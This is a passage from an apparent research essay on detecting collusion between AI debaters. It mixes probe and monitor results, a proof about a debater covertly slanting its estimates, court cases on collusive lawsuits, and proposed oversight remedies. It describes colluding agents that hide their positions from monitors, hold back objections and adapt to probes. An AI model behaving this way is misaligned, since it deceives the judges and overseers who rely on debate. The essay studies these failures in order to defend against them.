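| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Probes on agents with the goal trained into them and no instruction | 0.995 |

The second probe seemed to perform perfectly, but it relied mostly on the text of the instruction, including a note that told refusers they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed that text, the probe did only slightly better than guessing. They found smaller drops in performance with two other models and in a task where agents reviewed software.

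For the fourth probe, the researchers gave every agent the same prompt and let each one decide whether to collude. This is closer to what an overseer of AI debate would need, since debaters that collude on their own initiative have been given no instruction that a probe could detect. The probe picked up some information about the decision, but when set to raise a false alarm on 1% of honest groups, it caught only 45% of collusion attempts in the main committee test. If collusion is rare, false alarms could again outnumber real detections.

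The 0.995 result is the most encouraging because those agents had no instruction. The probes identified them even in messages written before any of them had publicly argued for the colluders' option. Mohsin and Rahman caution that the probes might have detected some other trace of the training that gave the agents their goal.

Monitoring the messages worked poorly. AI judges reached an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote, when they could see who had voted for the colluders' option, but only 0.67 before it. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. At a 1% false alarm rate, even a monitor given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts.

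Mohsin and Rahman always included at least one honest agent in these committees, but a debate has none if both debaters collude. One of their methods looks for members who stand out from the rest, and neither colluding debater would. The overseer would have to compare the debate with others known to be honest, which are difficult to obtain when the same model argues in all of them. Colluders may also adapt. According to Mohsin and Rahman, other researchers found that a probe caught fewer colluders at a fixed alarm threshold when they had been warned about it.

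### A correct verdict with a second aim

All of these methods are meant to detect debaters that coordinate against the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a problem that can arise even when the debate reaches the right verdict. In its example, a debater must show that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many arguments would prove the first point, so the debater picks those that also suggest the second. It wins the debate without saying anything false.

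The mathematical model uses an earlier debate protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Debater A claims that a long computation probably ends in "yes". At each step, A estimates the probability that the next digit is 1, and debater B may challenge the estimate. If B does, the judge checks that single step, and the result settles the debate. If B never challenges an estimate, the judge accepts the final output.

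A also knows a hidden fact Q, which is either +1 or −1. Instead of an honest estimate, A reports

honest estimate + Δ × Q,

where Δ is a small shift. All the estimates are then slightly too high if Q is +1 and slightly too low if it is −1, which affects the digits that the judge sees. B challenges only when A's estimate differs from its own by at least 1/(2d). The number d is at least 150, and is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors.

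Holland and colleagues prove that a shift Δ below 1/(16d) hardly affects A's chance of winning. Over T steps, however, the judge's information about Q grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until nothing about Q remains hidden. With d at 150, the limit on the shift is 1/2,400, and at that size Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The judge therefore learns about Q slowly, but each step is a tiny part of the computation, comparable to one word or word fragment written by a language model.

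As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let B challenge a pattern in A's estimates as well as a single estimate. B averages A's errors over the last W steps, keeping track of whether each was too high or too low. Random errors mostly cancel out, so a steady shift shows up in the average. The smallest shift B can detect is about 1/(d√W), so detecting shifts below 1/(16d) requires a window of more than 256 steps. When the correct answer is "yes", they prove that an unbiased debater wins at least three-fifths of the time, while one with a detectable steady shift wins at most one time in 150.

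The check makes more work for the judge, and the proof covers only a steady shift. Holland and colleagues have not tested the check on trained models. An overseer of debates in ordinary language would have no exact probabilities to average, so it would need some other measure of slant, such as how often a debater's evidence in a long debate pointed to the same side issue.

The proof also assumes that B looks for the bias and reports it, which a copy of A with the same second aim might not do. Under the original rules, B would lose nothing by staying silent, because the judge would reject a complaint about such a small error. An exploration guarantee would not help, since neither debater would be giving up reward. With the new check, B could win by reporting the bias, so it would lose the debate if it stayed silent.

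## Trump v. IRS and earlier lawsuits with one party behind both sides

American federal courts refuse to decide a lawsuit whose parties only pretend to oppose each other. To detect this, judges look beyond the arguments to who hired the lawyers, who controls the parties, and whether each side acted as a real opponent would. In July 2026, a federal judge in Florida applied this rule to President Donald Trump's $10 billion lawsuit against two agencies of his own government, mainly because Trump controlled both sides. That test doesn't help in self-play, where the same model argues both sides by design. But the judge also compared the government's conduct with how it had fought the same claim when other people brought it, and developers could similarly compare how a debater responds to the same claim from different opponents.

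### Why courts insist on real opponents

The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which judges take to require adversity, meaning that the parties must actually be opposed. An early case on this requirement is *Lord v. Veazie*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1850. Veazie had given Lord a deed guaranteeing certain rights that someone else also claimed, and Lord sued him, supposedly over whether the guarantee was good. The two men were brothers-in-law who wanted the same answer and had made a contract in order to bring the suit. As Justia's *Adverse Litigants* recounts, they agreed on the facts and consented to a judgment without any judge deciding the question, so that they could take it to the Supreme Court. Outsiders whose interests that answer would have damaged exposed the arrangement in sworn statements. The Supreme Court declared the lower court's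 judgment void and called such a pretended dispute a punishable contempt of court.

In later cases, the two sides shared an interest in other ways. In *Muskrat v. United States* (1911), Congress had authorised a group of Native Americans to sue the government to test a law about their land, with the lawyers on both sides paid from tribal funds. The Supreme Court refused to decide the case because the government had no interest opposed to theirs. In an 1892 case, two mining companies began as real opponents, but the same people then gained control of both, and the Court held that the dispute had ended.

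Courts have not applied the rule consistently. Justia lists famous decisions in suits that friendly parties contrived and one side financed, including *Dred Scott* in 1857. In 1936, the Supreme Court decided a case in which the president of a coal company had sued the company, whose vice president was his father.

### A tenant who never met his lawyer

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Johnson* (1943) concerned a wartime law that capped rents. A tenant in Indiana sued his landlord, Johnson, for charging more than the cap and demanded triple damages. Johnson replied that the law was unconstitutional. The trial court agreed and dismissed the suit, so the tenant's claim gave Johnson a ruling against the law.

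The federal government had joined the case to defend the law. Before the court entered the dismissal, the government asked it to reopen the case as collusive and submitted a sworn statement from the tenant. He had sued under a false name at Johnson's request. He had never hired, paid or met the lawyer who represented him, and Johnson had assured him that the suit would cost him nothing. He had not read the complaint, and he learned from a newspaper how much money he was demanding. Johnson denied none of this and admitted that his own lawyer had undertaken to find the tenant a lawyer. The trial court's opinion suggests that nobody filed a brief for the tenant.

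The trial court refused to reopen the case, and the government appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the judgment and held that the trial court should have dismissed the suit as collusive.

The suit was collusive because Johnson's side had chosen the person who was supposed to oppose him. The equivalent in AI debate would be a proposer selecting its own critic. The suit was collusive even though the government did not allege that anyone had given the court false facts, and even though the court had heard from one real opponent, the government, which defended the law.

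### From a $10 billion claim to a settlement

Trump's lawsuit began with a real injury. Charles Littlejohn, who worked for a contractor to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, leaked the tax information of Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. He pleaded guilty in October 2023 at a hearing that one of Trump's lawyers attended, and received a five-year prison sentence. The law lets victims sue within two years of discovering such a leak, and the damages include $1,000 for each unauthorised disclosure.

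On January 29, 2026, Trump, two of his sons and the Trump Organization sued the IRS and the Treasury for at least $10 billion. At $1,000 per disclosure, $10 billion would require ten million disclosures. Reason reports that Trump told journalists a few days later, "I'm supposed to work out a settlement with myself."

The government had 60 days to respond. Three days before the deadline, Trump's lawyers asked the court to give the government another 90 days so that the two sides could negotiate. They wrote that the government's lawyers agreed, but did not name any of them. Judge Kathleen Williams then asked both sides to explain in writing whether they were really opposed, and appointed outside lawyers to advise her on the law.

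Neither side answered. On May 18, Trump's lawyers filed a two-page notice dropping the case. The notice took effect without the judge's approval. Williams said this was three days before the briefs were due, while Thomson Reuters' *Former Judges Want Trump IRS Suit to Resume* (2026) gives two days. The Justice Department then announced a settlement in which the government would apologise to Trump and create a $1.776 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" for people who claimed that the government had used the law against them unfairly. Williams closed the case that day, but Michigan Public's *Judge dismisses Trump's IRS lawsuit, paving the way for a settlement* (2026) reports that she criticised the government for not giving her any settlement documents.

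The next day, acting attorney general Todd Blanche, who had been Trump's personal defence lawyer, signed a further order. It released Trump, his relatives and his companies from a wide range of government claims, including any over tax returns they had already filed. When asked in Congress why Williams had not reviewed the settlement, Blanche replied that "there is no judge", since the case was over. Two weeks later he told Congress that the fund would not go ahead, but he did not withdraw the release.

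On May 27, 35 former federal judges asked Williams to reopen the case, calling it a fraud on the court. She ordered Trump's lawyers to respond, and they denied any collusion.

### The July 13 ruling

In *Trump v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Williams ruled that the parties had never been opposed. Trump could dismiss the officials who ran both agencies. An executive order he had issued in 2025 also barred government employees from contradicting his or the attorney general's legal positions in court unless one of them authorised it. The government's lawyers therefore needed permission from Trump or the attorney general to contest his claim.

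Williams also examined how the government handled the case. She described how it had defended itself when other victims of the same leaker sued the same agencies.

| Lawsuit | Who sued | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Griffin*, 2022 | A private individual | Asked the court to dismiss the claims, then denied several of them and claimed legal immunity | An apology, after two years of litigation |
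| *Safe Harbor*, 2025 | Private plaintiffs, on behalf of a group | Asked the court to dismiss the claims, then argued that it was immune and that the claims were too late | Still undecided in July 2026 |
| *Trump*, 2026 | The president, two sons and their company | Filed nothing in 109 days | An apology, a $1.776 billion fund and a release from government claims |

In these earlier cases, the government had disputed the deadline and the amount of damages, and had argued that it was not liable for the actions of a contractor's employee. All three objections were available against Trump. The deadline objection looked especially strong, because he sued two years and three months after his lawyer attended Littlejohn's hearing.

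Williams also compared the case with other settlements worth billions, such as Volkswagen's over diesel emissions, where the court's record ran to 8,281 entries. This comparison is weaker than the one with *Griffin* and *Safe Harbor*, because the billion-dollar disputes were about different things and involved many more people. *Griffin* and *Safe Harbor* had the same defendants and leaker as *Trump v. IRS* and differed mainly in who was suing.

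She concluded that Trump's side had brought the suit in bad faith, to make a private arrangement look like the settlement of a real court case. She referred one of Trump's lawyers, Alejandro Brito, to the Florida Bar for possible discipline, and barred another for a year from applying to appear in her district's courts. She also invited the former judges and some other outside participants to claim their costs from Trump's side. The former judges asked for $4,610.83 and a group of former IRS officials asked for $39,000, according to Law&Crime.

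Williams prohibited presenting the agreement in official proceedings as the settlement of this lawsuit. She wrote that the settlement had no viable basis in law or fact, but that its validity as a private agreement was "not before this Court", and she left open whether anyone had committed fraud on the court. An article on the website of Rep. Larson's office, *Donald Trump's $1.8B IRS Deal Thrown Out By Judge* (2026), reported that she had struck the settlement down. Larson and Tillman (2026), in *Judge Rules Trump IRS Immunity Deal Has No 'Basis in Law'*, reported more accurately that she had barred Trump and his administration from citing it in future proceedings.

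### The case for Trump and the government

Trump's lawyers argue on appeal that Williams made a basic legal error, because a president's authority over an agency does not stop the two from being opponents in court (Law&Crime, *Trump lawyers seek 'immediate' halt to judge's 'gag order'*, 2026). They add that she had no proof of collusion, gave the lawyers too little notice that their careers were at risk, and silenced the president on a public matter.

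The first argument has some support in *United States v. Windsor* (2013). The government agreed with a widow that the law denying her a tax refund was unconstitutional, but still refused to pay her. The Supreme Court decided the case because she could not get the money without a ruling. Williams answered that the widow did not control the government, whereas Trump could get what he wanted without a ruling. She accepted that he had a right to sue over the leak, and thought a quick settlement might have been understandable if he had sued on time as a private citizen.

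The government supports the appeal. According to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ lawyer just called out for 'lack of respect'* (2026), it argues that nobody needs to file a lawsuit to settle with the government, that Trump would have avoided a public lawsuit if he had planned to collude, and that the parties never asked Williams to approve anything. Williams had instead reasoned that if the lawsuit was unnecessary, its purpose must have been to give the settlement a legitimacy it would otherwise have lacked.

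The fact that the suit was public is weak evidence that the parties were really opposed. The adversity rule depends on what the parties want, and they can openly want the same thing. Lord and Veazie even included their contract in the papers they gave the court.

The government's best point is that it settled instead of repeating arguments that other courts had rejected. Courts had refused to dismiss *Safe Harbor* and part of *Griffin* at an early stage, but the government kept defending both cases afterward. Griffin had also sued well within the time limit, so his case could not have decided whether Trump's claim was too late.

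Law360's *11th Circ. Won't Pause Sanctions Against Trump In IRS Case* reports that on September 29 the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, refused to suspend the sanctions during the appeal. Democracy Defenders Action's *35 Retired Federal Judges Urge Eleventh Circuit to Reject Trump Appeal* (2026) adds that the court doubted whether it could hear the appeal yet and found that Trump's side had not shown it was likely to win its free-speech argument about official proceedings. This account comes from an organisation that represents the former judges, who filed their own brief on December 4. The appeal was still undecided then, so a higher court could yet reject Williams's reasoning.

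### Which signs would appear in an AI debate

Williams relied mainly on three signs:

1. Common control: Trump had power over the officials he was suing and over their lawyers.
2. No defence: the government filed nothing.
3. Silence on familiar objections: the government did not use arguments it had used against other people with the same claim.

A sign is useful only if it appears more often when the parties are colluding than when they are not. In terms of odds,

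odds of collusion after seeing the sign = odds before × (how often it appears with collusion / how often it appears without).

In self-play, one model argues both sides, so common control is present in every debate whether or not the debaters collude. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it does not change the odds of collusion. A court can treat common control as suspicious because most plaintiffs do not run the organisation they are suing.

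In an AI debate, a judge would easily see that one side had offered no defence, but that side might honestly agree with its opponent. Debaters that wanted to deceive the judge would also probably put up some opposition, since a critic can appear to be trying by making a few harmless objections.

The third sign is more promising. Suppose critics omit their usual objections in 60% of collusive debates and 5% of honest ones. Seeing the omission would multiply the odds of collusion by 12. If one debate in 100 is collusive, the probability would rise to about 11%, enough to justify a closer look but not a penalty.

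Williams also noted a *New York Times* report that IRS officials had written a 25-page memorandum, still unpublished, describing major flaws in Trump's claims and the defences available. If the report is right, the government had the arguments and chose not to use them. An AI critic would provide the same kind of evidence if its private reasoning mentioned a flaw that it left out of its statement to the judge. Developers could search for such cases directly, although a critic might also leave out a flaw because it expected the judge not to understand it.

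### Why self-play differs from suing yourself

Self-play looks like the situation that the adversity rule forbids, but it differs in who sets the incentives. Government lawyers who opposed Trump would have been opposing the person with ultimate power over their jobs. In AI debate, the developer sets the rewards and wants the critic to win whenever the answer is bad.

A simplified version of the training calculation shows how one model can learn to oppose itself. Let r be the proposer's reward, so that the critic's is −r. Let P be the change to the model's weights that would make the proposer's statements more likely, and C the change that would do the same for the critic's. After the debate, training adjusts the weights in proportion to

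r × P + (−r) × C.

If the critic wins by exposing a false claim, r is −1 and the adjustment is C − P. The model becomes more likely to expose such claims as a critic and less likely to make them as a proposer. The rewards add to zero, but the changes don't cancel out because they affect different statements in different roles. If the developer gave each role the sum of both rewards, both terms would be zero and the model would learn nothing from winning or losing.

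A court has no comparable way to make a controlled party oppose the one controlling it. It can only refuse to hear the case or look for another opponent. This difference is a good reason not to ban self-play just because federal courts would reject a lawsuit with the same structure. But the reward only creates pressure to compete. As the payoff example showed, it has little effect on a critic that almost never exposes the flaw, and copies of one model may be able to coordinate without exchanging messages.

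Debaters also cannot settle out of court, because their reward depends on the judge. Trump could get a fund and a release without a verdict. The nearest equivalent to a settlement in a debate is a critic resigning early, which ends the debate before the judge has looked closely at the answer. Trump's notice similarly ended his lawsuit just after Williams had asked whether it was real. A developer could prevent early resignations by barring either debater from resigning until both have answered the judge's outstanding questions.

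### Comparing a debater with its own record

Williams's comparison worked because the government had a record of defending itself against people who did not control it. A model that has only debated copies of itself has no such record, so the developer would have to create one by having the model debate unrelated models on the same kinds of question, with the same judge and word limit.

The developer would then choose some common objections, such as a missing control group or a claim that does not follow from the data. People or a trusted model would mark the debates in which each objection applied, and record whether the critic raised it. The measure for each objection is

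objection rate = debates in which the critic raised it / debates in which it applied.

Suppose that a critic points out missing control groups in 160 of 200 debates against unrelated models, a rate of 80%, but in only 50 of 100 against its own copies. The difference is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.057,

or about six points. A gap five times that size is very unlikely to be chance. Unlike a test with planted flaws, this comparison uses ordinary debates, so the critic has no artificial mistakes to recognise. It also does not need the correct answer to the question under debate, although someone must still be able to tell when an objection applies.

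A developer could have far more data than a court. Williams described only two earlier cases in detail. If someone knew nothing else about the government, a standard rule of thumb (Laplace's rule of succession) would put the chance that it fights the next case, after fighting n out of n, at

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

For two cases this is 75%, so a third case without a defence would not be very surprising on its own. For 200 cases it is about 99.5%. Williams could draw a firm conclusion from two cases only because she had other evidence, including the executive order.

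A gap in the record can have innocent causes. The government's explanation was that courts had rejected its arguments. Similarly, a critic in training may stop raising an objection because the judge has stopped rewarding it. The developer could check this by comparing the critic with a version saved earlier in training, and by looking at whether it dropped the objection against every opponent or only against its copies. If copies of the model write better answers than other models do, the remaining flaws may also be harder to find, and the critic would object to those answers less often even without collusion. Having the critic review the same answer several times, with only the stated author changed, would help to separate these explanations.

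The sandbagging tests based on exam statistics, one of which used a model's past results, give some support to this approach. But those models were answering test questions, and performance is much easier to measure on a test than in an argument.

The method would miss a critic that had always held back, because its record would contain the same omissions as its current debates. It would also miss a critic that raised its usual objections but argued them badly. The government could have hidden its lack of opposition better by filing its standard motion to dismiss and then losing. An overseer should therefore record both whether the critic raised an objection and whether it pursued that objection to a point the judge could check.

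Developers should be careful about using the objection rate as a reward. A critic rewarded for matching its record might repeat familiar objections whether or not they applied, much as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to quibble over wording. It would be safer to use the rate to choose which debates people examine.

### Who would notice, and what could they do?

In each lawsuit, someone other than the two parties had both a reason to object and the skill to do so. In *Lord v. Veazie*, people whose own interests were at stake objected. In *Johnson*, the government objected, since it stood to lose its rent law. In Trump's case, Williams raised the question, and the former judges pursued it after the case had closed. An ordinary AI debate has nobody in that position. Comparing records partly solves this problem, because a program can check every transcript without anyone having to suspect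 collusion first.

*Johnson* also depended on a confession from the tenant, Johnson's supposed opponent, which was convincing largely because Johnson did not dispute it. A developer could offer a model a reward for reporting that it or a copy of it had deliberately underperformed. The developer would need to verify the report, because the model might invent collusion to earn the reward.

Courts usually dismiss such a case or cancel the judgment. Similarly, a developer can discard the verdict of a sham debate instead of training on it. This stops the debate from rewarding either debater, but it does not deter collusion. A colluding pair's rewards average out to zero over many debates anyway, so the pair would lose little. Penalizing both debaters might deter them more, but the rewards would no longer be zero-sum, which could give the debaters a new reason to cooperate.

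Dismissal also did not punish Trump, who had already dropped the case. Williams instead prevented the parties from presenting their agreement as the settlement of a real lawsuit, without deciding whether the agreement was valid. Developers could similarly stop counting the answer from a suspicious debate as one that had survived criticism, without assuming that it was wrong, and have a different critic examine it before anyone relied on it.

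## United States v. Adams and opponents appointed by the court

Opposing parties in a court case sometimes come to want the same result, leaving nobody to argue the other side even though the judge may still have a decision to make. American judges have responded by appointing a lawyer to supply the missing arguments, by letting an outsider join the case, or by ruling that they have nothing to decide. A similar problem arises in AI debate when the critic agrees with the proposer. A developer could then add a third debater built from a different model. This would not make debate much more expensive, but it would help little if the third debater missed the same flaws as the first two.

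### The prosecution of Eric Adams

In September 2024, a federal grand jury charged Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, with bribery, fraud and soliciting illegal foreign campaign contributions. The trial was due to start in April 2025. In February, after a change of president, Emil Bove, a senior Justice Department official, told the New York prosecutors to drop the case. As Judge Dale Ho recounts in *United States v. Adams* (2025), Bove said the department had not assessed the strength of the evidence. He objected that the prosecution looked improper, interfered with the mayoral election and kept Adams from helping with federal immigration enforcement. The chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, Danielle Sassoon, protested and offered to resign, and Bove accepted. Several other prosecutors resigned.

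Federal prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop charges after an indictment. The Justice Department asked Ho to dismiss the case without prejudice, which would have left it free to bring the same charges again, and Adams agreed in writing. Sassoon had written that Adams's lawyers offered help with immigration enforcement in return for the dismissal. The lawyers denied it, and Adams swore in court that nobody had promised him anything else for his consent.

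With both sides in agreement, Ho said that "adversarial testing" can help a judge decide. He appointed Paul Clement, a former solicitor general, to argue as amicus. Ho gave Clement and the parties questions, including whether Ho could consider evidence beyond the request and what would happen if he denied the request.

Clement (2025), in *Brief of Court-Appointed Amicus Curiae Paul D. Clement*, advised Ho to dismiss the case with prejudice, so that the government could never bring these charges again. He argued that the rule lets a judge choose whether a dismissal is with or without prejudice, but does not let the judge force a prosecution to continue. If the charges could be revived, the mayor might seem to be serving the government instead of the city.

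Ho followed this advice on April 2. The government had asked for a dismissal that would let it charge Adams again. "Everything here smacks of a bargain," Ho wrote, and he dismissed the case permanently so that the government could not use the charges to extract further concessions from Adams.

Several groups that had volunteered as amici wanted Ho to refuse the dismissal altogether. He thought many of their arguments had merit, but a court cannot force the Justice Department to prosecute. He also knew of no power that would let a court appoint an independent prosecutor, except in cases of criminal contempt.

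### How much the appointed lawyer changed

Clement opposed the government only on the terms of the dismissal. Adams had asked for a dismissal with prejudice nine days before Clement filed his brief, and the government never objected, so Ho might have reached the same result without an amicus.

The volunteers provided the stronger opposition. They also gave Ho copies of Bove's instructions, Sassoon's letter and another prosecutor's resignation email, and he relied heavily on these documents in his account of how the government reached its decision. Similarly, a third debater would be more useful if it could read the first two debaters' private reasoning as well as their statements to the judge.

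Both sides tried to keep out one group of volunteers, some former federal prosecutors, because of the group's lawyers. Judge Ho let the group in anyway. Developers should likewise give the first two debaters no say in choosing the third, since a colluding pair would want a weak opponent.

### Opposed interests and opposed arguments

In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), a widow sought a tax refund. The government agreed with her about the law at issue, but its refusal to pay kept the dispute alive. The U.S. Supreme Court also wanted someone to defend the law, and a group of leaders from the House of Representatives did so. According to Certpool's copy of the docket, their lawyer was Clement.

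The Court also appointed a law professor, Vicki Jackson, to argue that it had no power to hear the case. In *Brief for Court-Appointed Amica Curiae Addressing Jurisdiction*, Jackson even disputed the House group's right to take part. The Court went ahead with the case. According to Justia, it gave weight to the House group's defence of the law and to the legal confusion that a dismissal would cause. It also worried that a dismissal would let the government's view of the law escape review.

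*Windsor* therefore treats opposed interests and opposed arguments as separate requirements. FindLaw's *Adversity Requirement for Justiciability Under Article III* gives another example, in which a law firm and a federal agency agreed that the agency's structure was unconstitutional. They were still opponents because the agency wanted to continue its enforcement action against the firm, which the firm wanted to stop.

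Under a zero-sum reward, a critic that agrees with the proposer still has an opposed interest, because it would get a higher reward by winning. The judge lacks only an opposing argument, which an appointed opponent can supply.

An opponent who loses can still be useful, because the judges hear the other side's arguments before they decide. The docket in SCOTUSblog's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* shows that in 2025 the Supreme Court let Democratic Party committees join a case about campaign spending limits and invited a lawyer, Roman Martinez, to defend the lower court's ruling. The government had refused to defend the limits, and the Court struck them down 6–3, according to MTSU's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026).

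### When courts find nothing to decide

Sometimes the two sides have neither opposed interests nor opposed arguments. In *Pool v. City of Houston* (2023), campaigners challenged the city's rules requiring people who circulate petitions to be registered voters. The city agreed from the beginning that the rules were unconstitutional and said it would not enforce them. The trial court declared them unconstitutional, and the campaigners appealed only over the wording of its judgment. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the dispute "faux", cancelled the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the suit.

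A federal judge in Missouri tried to do much the same in 2026. Missouri and six other states had sued over SAVE, a plan that lowered student-loan payments and forgave some debts. The Biden administration defended the plan, but the Trump administration stopped defending it. In the U.S. Department of Education's *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2025), the two sides asked the court to strike down the rule that created the plan.

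In *Missouri v. Trump*, Judge John Ross of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused the parties' request and dismissed the case. Congress had already voted to phase out SAVE, and the parties could carry out their settlement without him. The states objected that he was penalising them for settling. In a second order on March 4, Ross replied that most settlements are between opponents who still disagree but prefer a compromise to a long fight. These parties agreed about both the law and the remedy. Unlike the government in *Windsor*, neither was refusing to do anything the other wanted.

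Five days later, the Eighth Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Missouri v. Trump* (2026) and told Ross to enter the judgment the parties had requested. Ross then struck down the rule, with one exception. The appeals court gave no reasons, so its decision gives little guidance on when the parties' agreement ends a dispute. But it shows that trial judges cannot count on being able to refuse a joint request, even one that affects millions of borrowers who are not in the case.

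### When an outsider may join

An outsider who joins a case as a party has powers that an amicus lacks, including the right to appeal. Under Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an outsider has a right to join if it applies in time, the outcome could harm its interests, and no existing party adequately represents those interests. If an existing party has the same goal, courts usually presume that the party represents the outsider adequately. In the Fifth Circuit, the outsider can overcome this presumption by showing that the party colluded with the other side, has interests opposed to the outsider's, or failed to act.

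Any one of these is enough, so an outsider often does not have to prove collusion, which usually happens in private. Abandoning the defence of a law is a clear failure to act, but choosing different tactics usually is not.

A recent Texas case seemed to offer evidence on all of these grounds. In June 2025, the federal government sued Texas over a law that let some students without legal immigration status pay the lower tuition rate for state residents. Texas agreed that federal law overrode its own, and about six hours after the suit began, the court entered a judgment blocking the Texas law. A Justice Department official later said that the two sides had talked in advance. A student, a college and two advocacy groups asked to join the case and defend the law.

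The trial court turned them down, and the Fifth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. Judge Jerry Smith wrote in *United States v. Texas* (2026) that outsiders must first show that they have a legally sound defence. He found that they had none because federal law clearly overrode the Texas law, so he did not decide whether Texas had represented them adequately. Bloomberg Government's *Texas, DOJ Duck Collusion Claim in Migrant Tuition Program's End* (2026) reports that lawyers for the two governments did not directly address the accusation of collusion at the hearing. In September, the full court refused to rehear the case, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Hearing Denied Over Texas Law That Gave Illegal Immigrants In-State Tuition* (2026).

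MALDEF (2026), a civil rights organisation that represented some of the outsiders, complained that outsiders must now prove they will win before they can take part. Smith denied this and compared the requirement to the basic test that any legal claim must pass. His opinion did answer six of the outsiders' arguments, so the law received something like a defence 13 months after the court had blocked it.

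Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez, dissenting, doubted that the two governments had ever been opponents. She reconciled *Windsor* with *Pool* by asking whether the defendant would keep enforcing the law until a court stopped it. The government in *Windsor* would have, but Houston would not. Texas's position was unclear, and she wanted the trial court to investigate.

A developer should be wary of using a similar screening test for a third debater. If the judge had to approve an objection before hearing the full argument, it might reject the objections it most needed help to understand.

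### Whether the judge takes over the parties' role

In American courts, the parties decide what to argue about and the judge is supposed to stay neutral. A judge who picks an opponent and writes its questions has begun to run one side of the case. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned an appeals court's decision because the appeals judges had invited outside groups to argue issues that the judges had framed.

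Ho's appointment is easier to defend. He had to rule on the government's request anyway, and he asked Clement to help him do it. An amicus can't settle, appeal or keep a prosecution going, so those choices stayed with the parties. Bove himself accepted that Ho had broad discretion to invite amici. The objection is stronger when a judge uses an amicus to introduce a dispute that neither side raised.

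Developers write the rules of AI debate, so the limits on a judge's authority don't apply to them, but they could still create disputes where none exist. Like Kenton and colleagues' critic, a third debater rewarded only for disagreeing might learn to quibble. One remedy is to give it some answers that the other two debaters agree on and that people have already checked, and reward it for accepting the sound ones as well as attacking the flawed ones.

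### The safeguard in an AI debate

Agreement between the parties prompts courts to appoint an opponent, and it also appears in AI debates. A program could flag debates in which both sides gave the same answer, or in which the critic conceded or resigned without raising a serious objection. Agreement is a more informative sign of collusion than common control, but the program would also flag honest debaters who agree, and it could miss colluding debaters who stage a dispute.

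The program can call the third debater automatically, so nobody has to suspect collusion first. The reward for exposing a flaw gives this debater an incentive to speak up. The debater should come from a different developer, or at least a different training process, rather than be another copy of the same model.

A developer could have a stronger remedy than Ho, who could not make the government prosecute. The developer can restart the debate with the third debater as critic, and can also penalize silence. In the earlier payoff example, copies that expected to make the same choice preferred mutual silence whenever they placed any value v on a hidden flaw. Suppose a third debater reviews every agreement and exposes a flaw with probability m. If it succeeds, the proposer and the silent critic each score −1, and the third debater scores +2.

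Over the two debates, each silent debater loses 1 as critic and earns 1 − 2m on average as proposer, for a total reward of −2m. On average, 2(1 − m) flaws stay hidden. Mutual silence is therefore worth

2v(1 − m) − 2m,

while mutual exposure is still worth 0. Silence is now the better choice only if

v > m/(1 − m).

v has to be above 1.5 if m is 0.6, but only above 0.25 if m is 0.2. The pair could also avoid the third debater by staging a disagreement, so the developer should send the third debater a random sample of contested debates. If the third debater reviews only 5% of contested debates and exposes 60% of the flaws in those, m is just 0.03 for a staged dispute, which leaves almost no deterrent.

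### When to call the third debater, and what it costs

Let a be the chance that an agreed answer is flawed, L the harm that a flawed answer would do, and c the cost of calling the third debater, including the time spent on its false alarms. Calling it is worthwhile if

a × m × L > c.

If 10% of agreed answers are flawed and the third debater catches 60% of them, calling it is worthwhile only when a flawed answer would do at least about 17 times as much harm as the call costs. A developer might therefore skip the call for a trivial question but make it whenever the answer could affect safety.

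If 20% of debates end in agreement and each review costs as much as a full debate, reviewing every agreement raises the total cost by 20%. Also reviewing a random 5% of the other debates adds four percentage points (0.05 × 80%). Reviewing every debate would double the cost. These figures exclude the cost of obtaining a second model good enough to challenge the first, which could be much larger.

The developer could instead discard every debate that ended in agreement, as the court did with *Pool*. That would throw away a fifth of the debates. With the same 10% error rate, nine out of ten of the discarded answers would be sound.

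### If the third debater makes the same mistakes

The third debater sees mostly the flaws that the first two missed or hid, so its success rate on flaws in general may be misleading. In the table's example, 200 of 1,000 debates end in agreement, on 20 flawed answers and 180 sound ones. The table compares two possible third debaters. One makes errors that are independent of the first two's and catches 60% of the flaws. The other shares most of their blind spots and catches 20%, close to the rate for the worst pair that Chen and colleagues measured. Both also persuade the judge to reject 5% of the sound answers.

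| | Independent errors | Matching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers caught | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Sound answers wrongly rejected | 9 of 180 | 9 of 180 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 57% | 31% |
| Chance that an answer is flawed after the third debater accepts it | 4.5% | 8.6% |

Before the review, an agreed answer had a 10% chance of being flawed. The review cuts that chance by more than half if the third debater's errors are independent of the first two's, but barely changes it if all three make the same errors. The developer might also trust the answer more than before, because three debaters now agree on it. Even with independent errors, nearly half of the rejections are wrong, so a successful objection should lead to a closer check rather than automatic rejection.

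A developer can estimate the overlap before relying on a third debater. The first pair debates answers with planted flaws, and the third debater then reviews only the flawed answers that both accepted. If it catches 60% of planted flaws overall but only 20% of those the pair let through, the developer should use the lower figure for m. Even that figure could be too high if the third debater could tell that the flaws were planted.

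## The Bluetooth headset settlement and deals at the expense of absent class members

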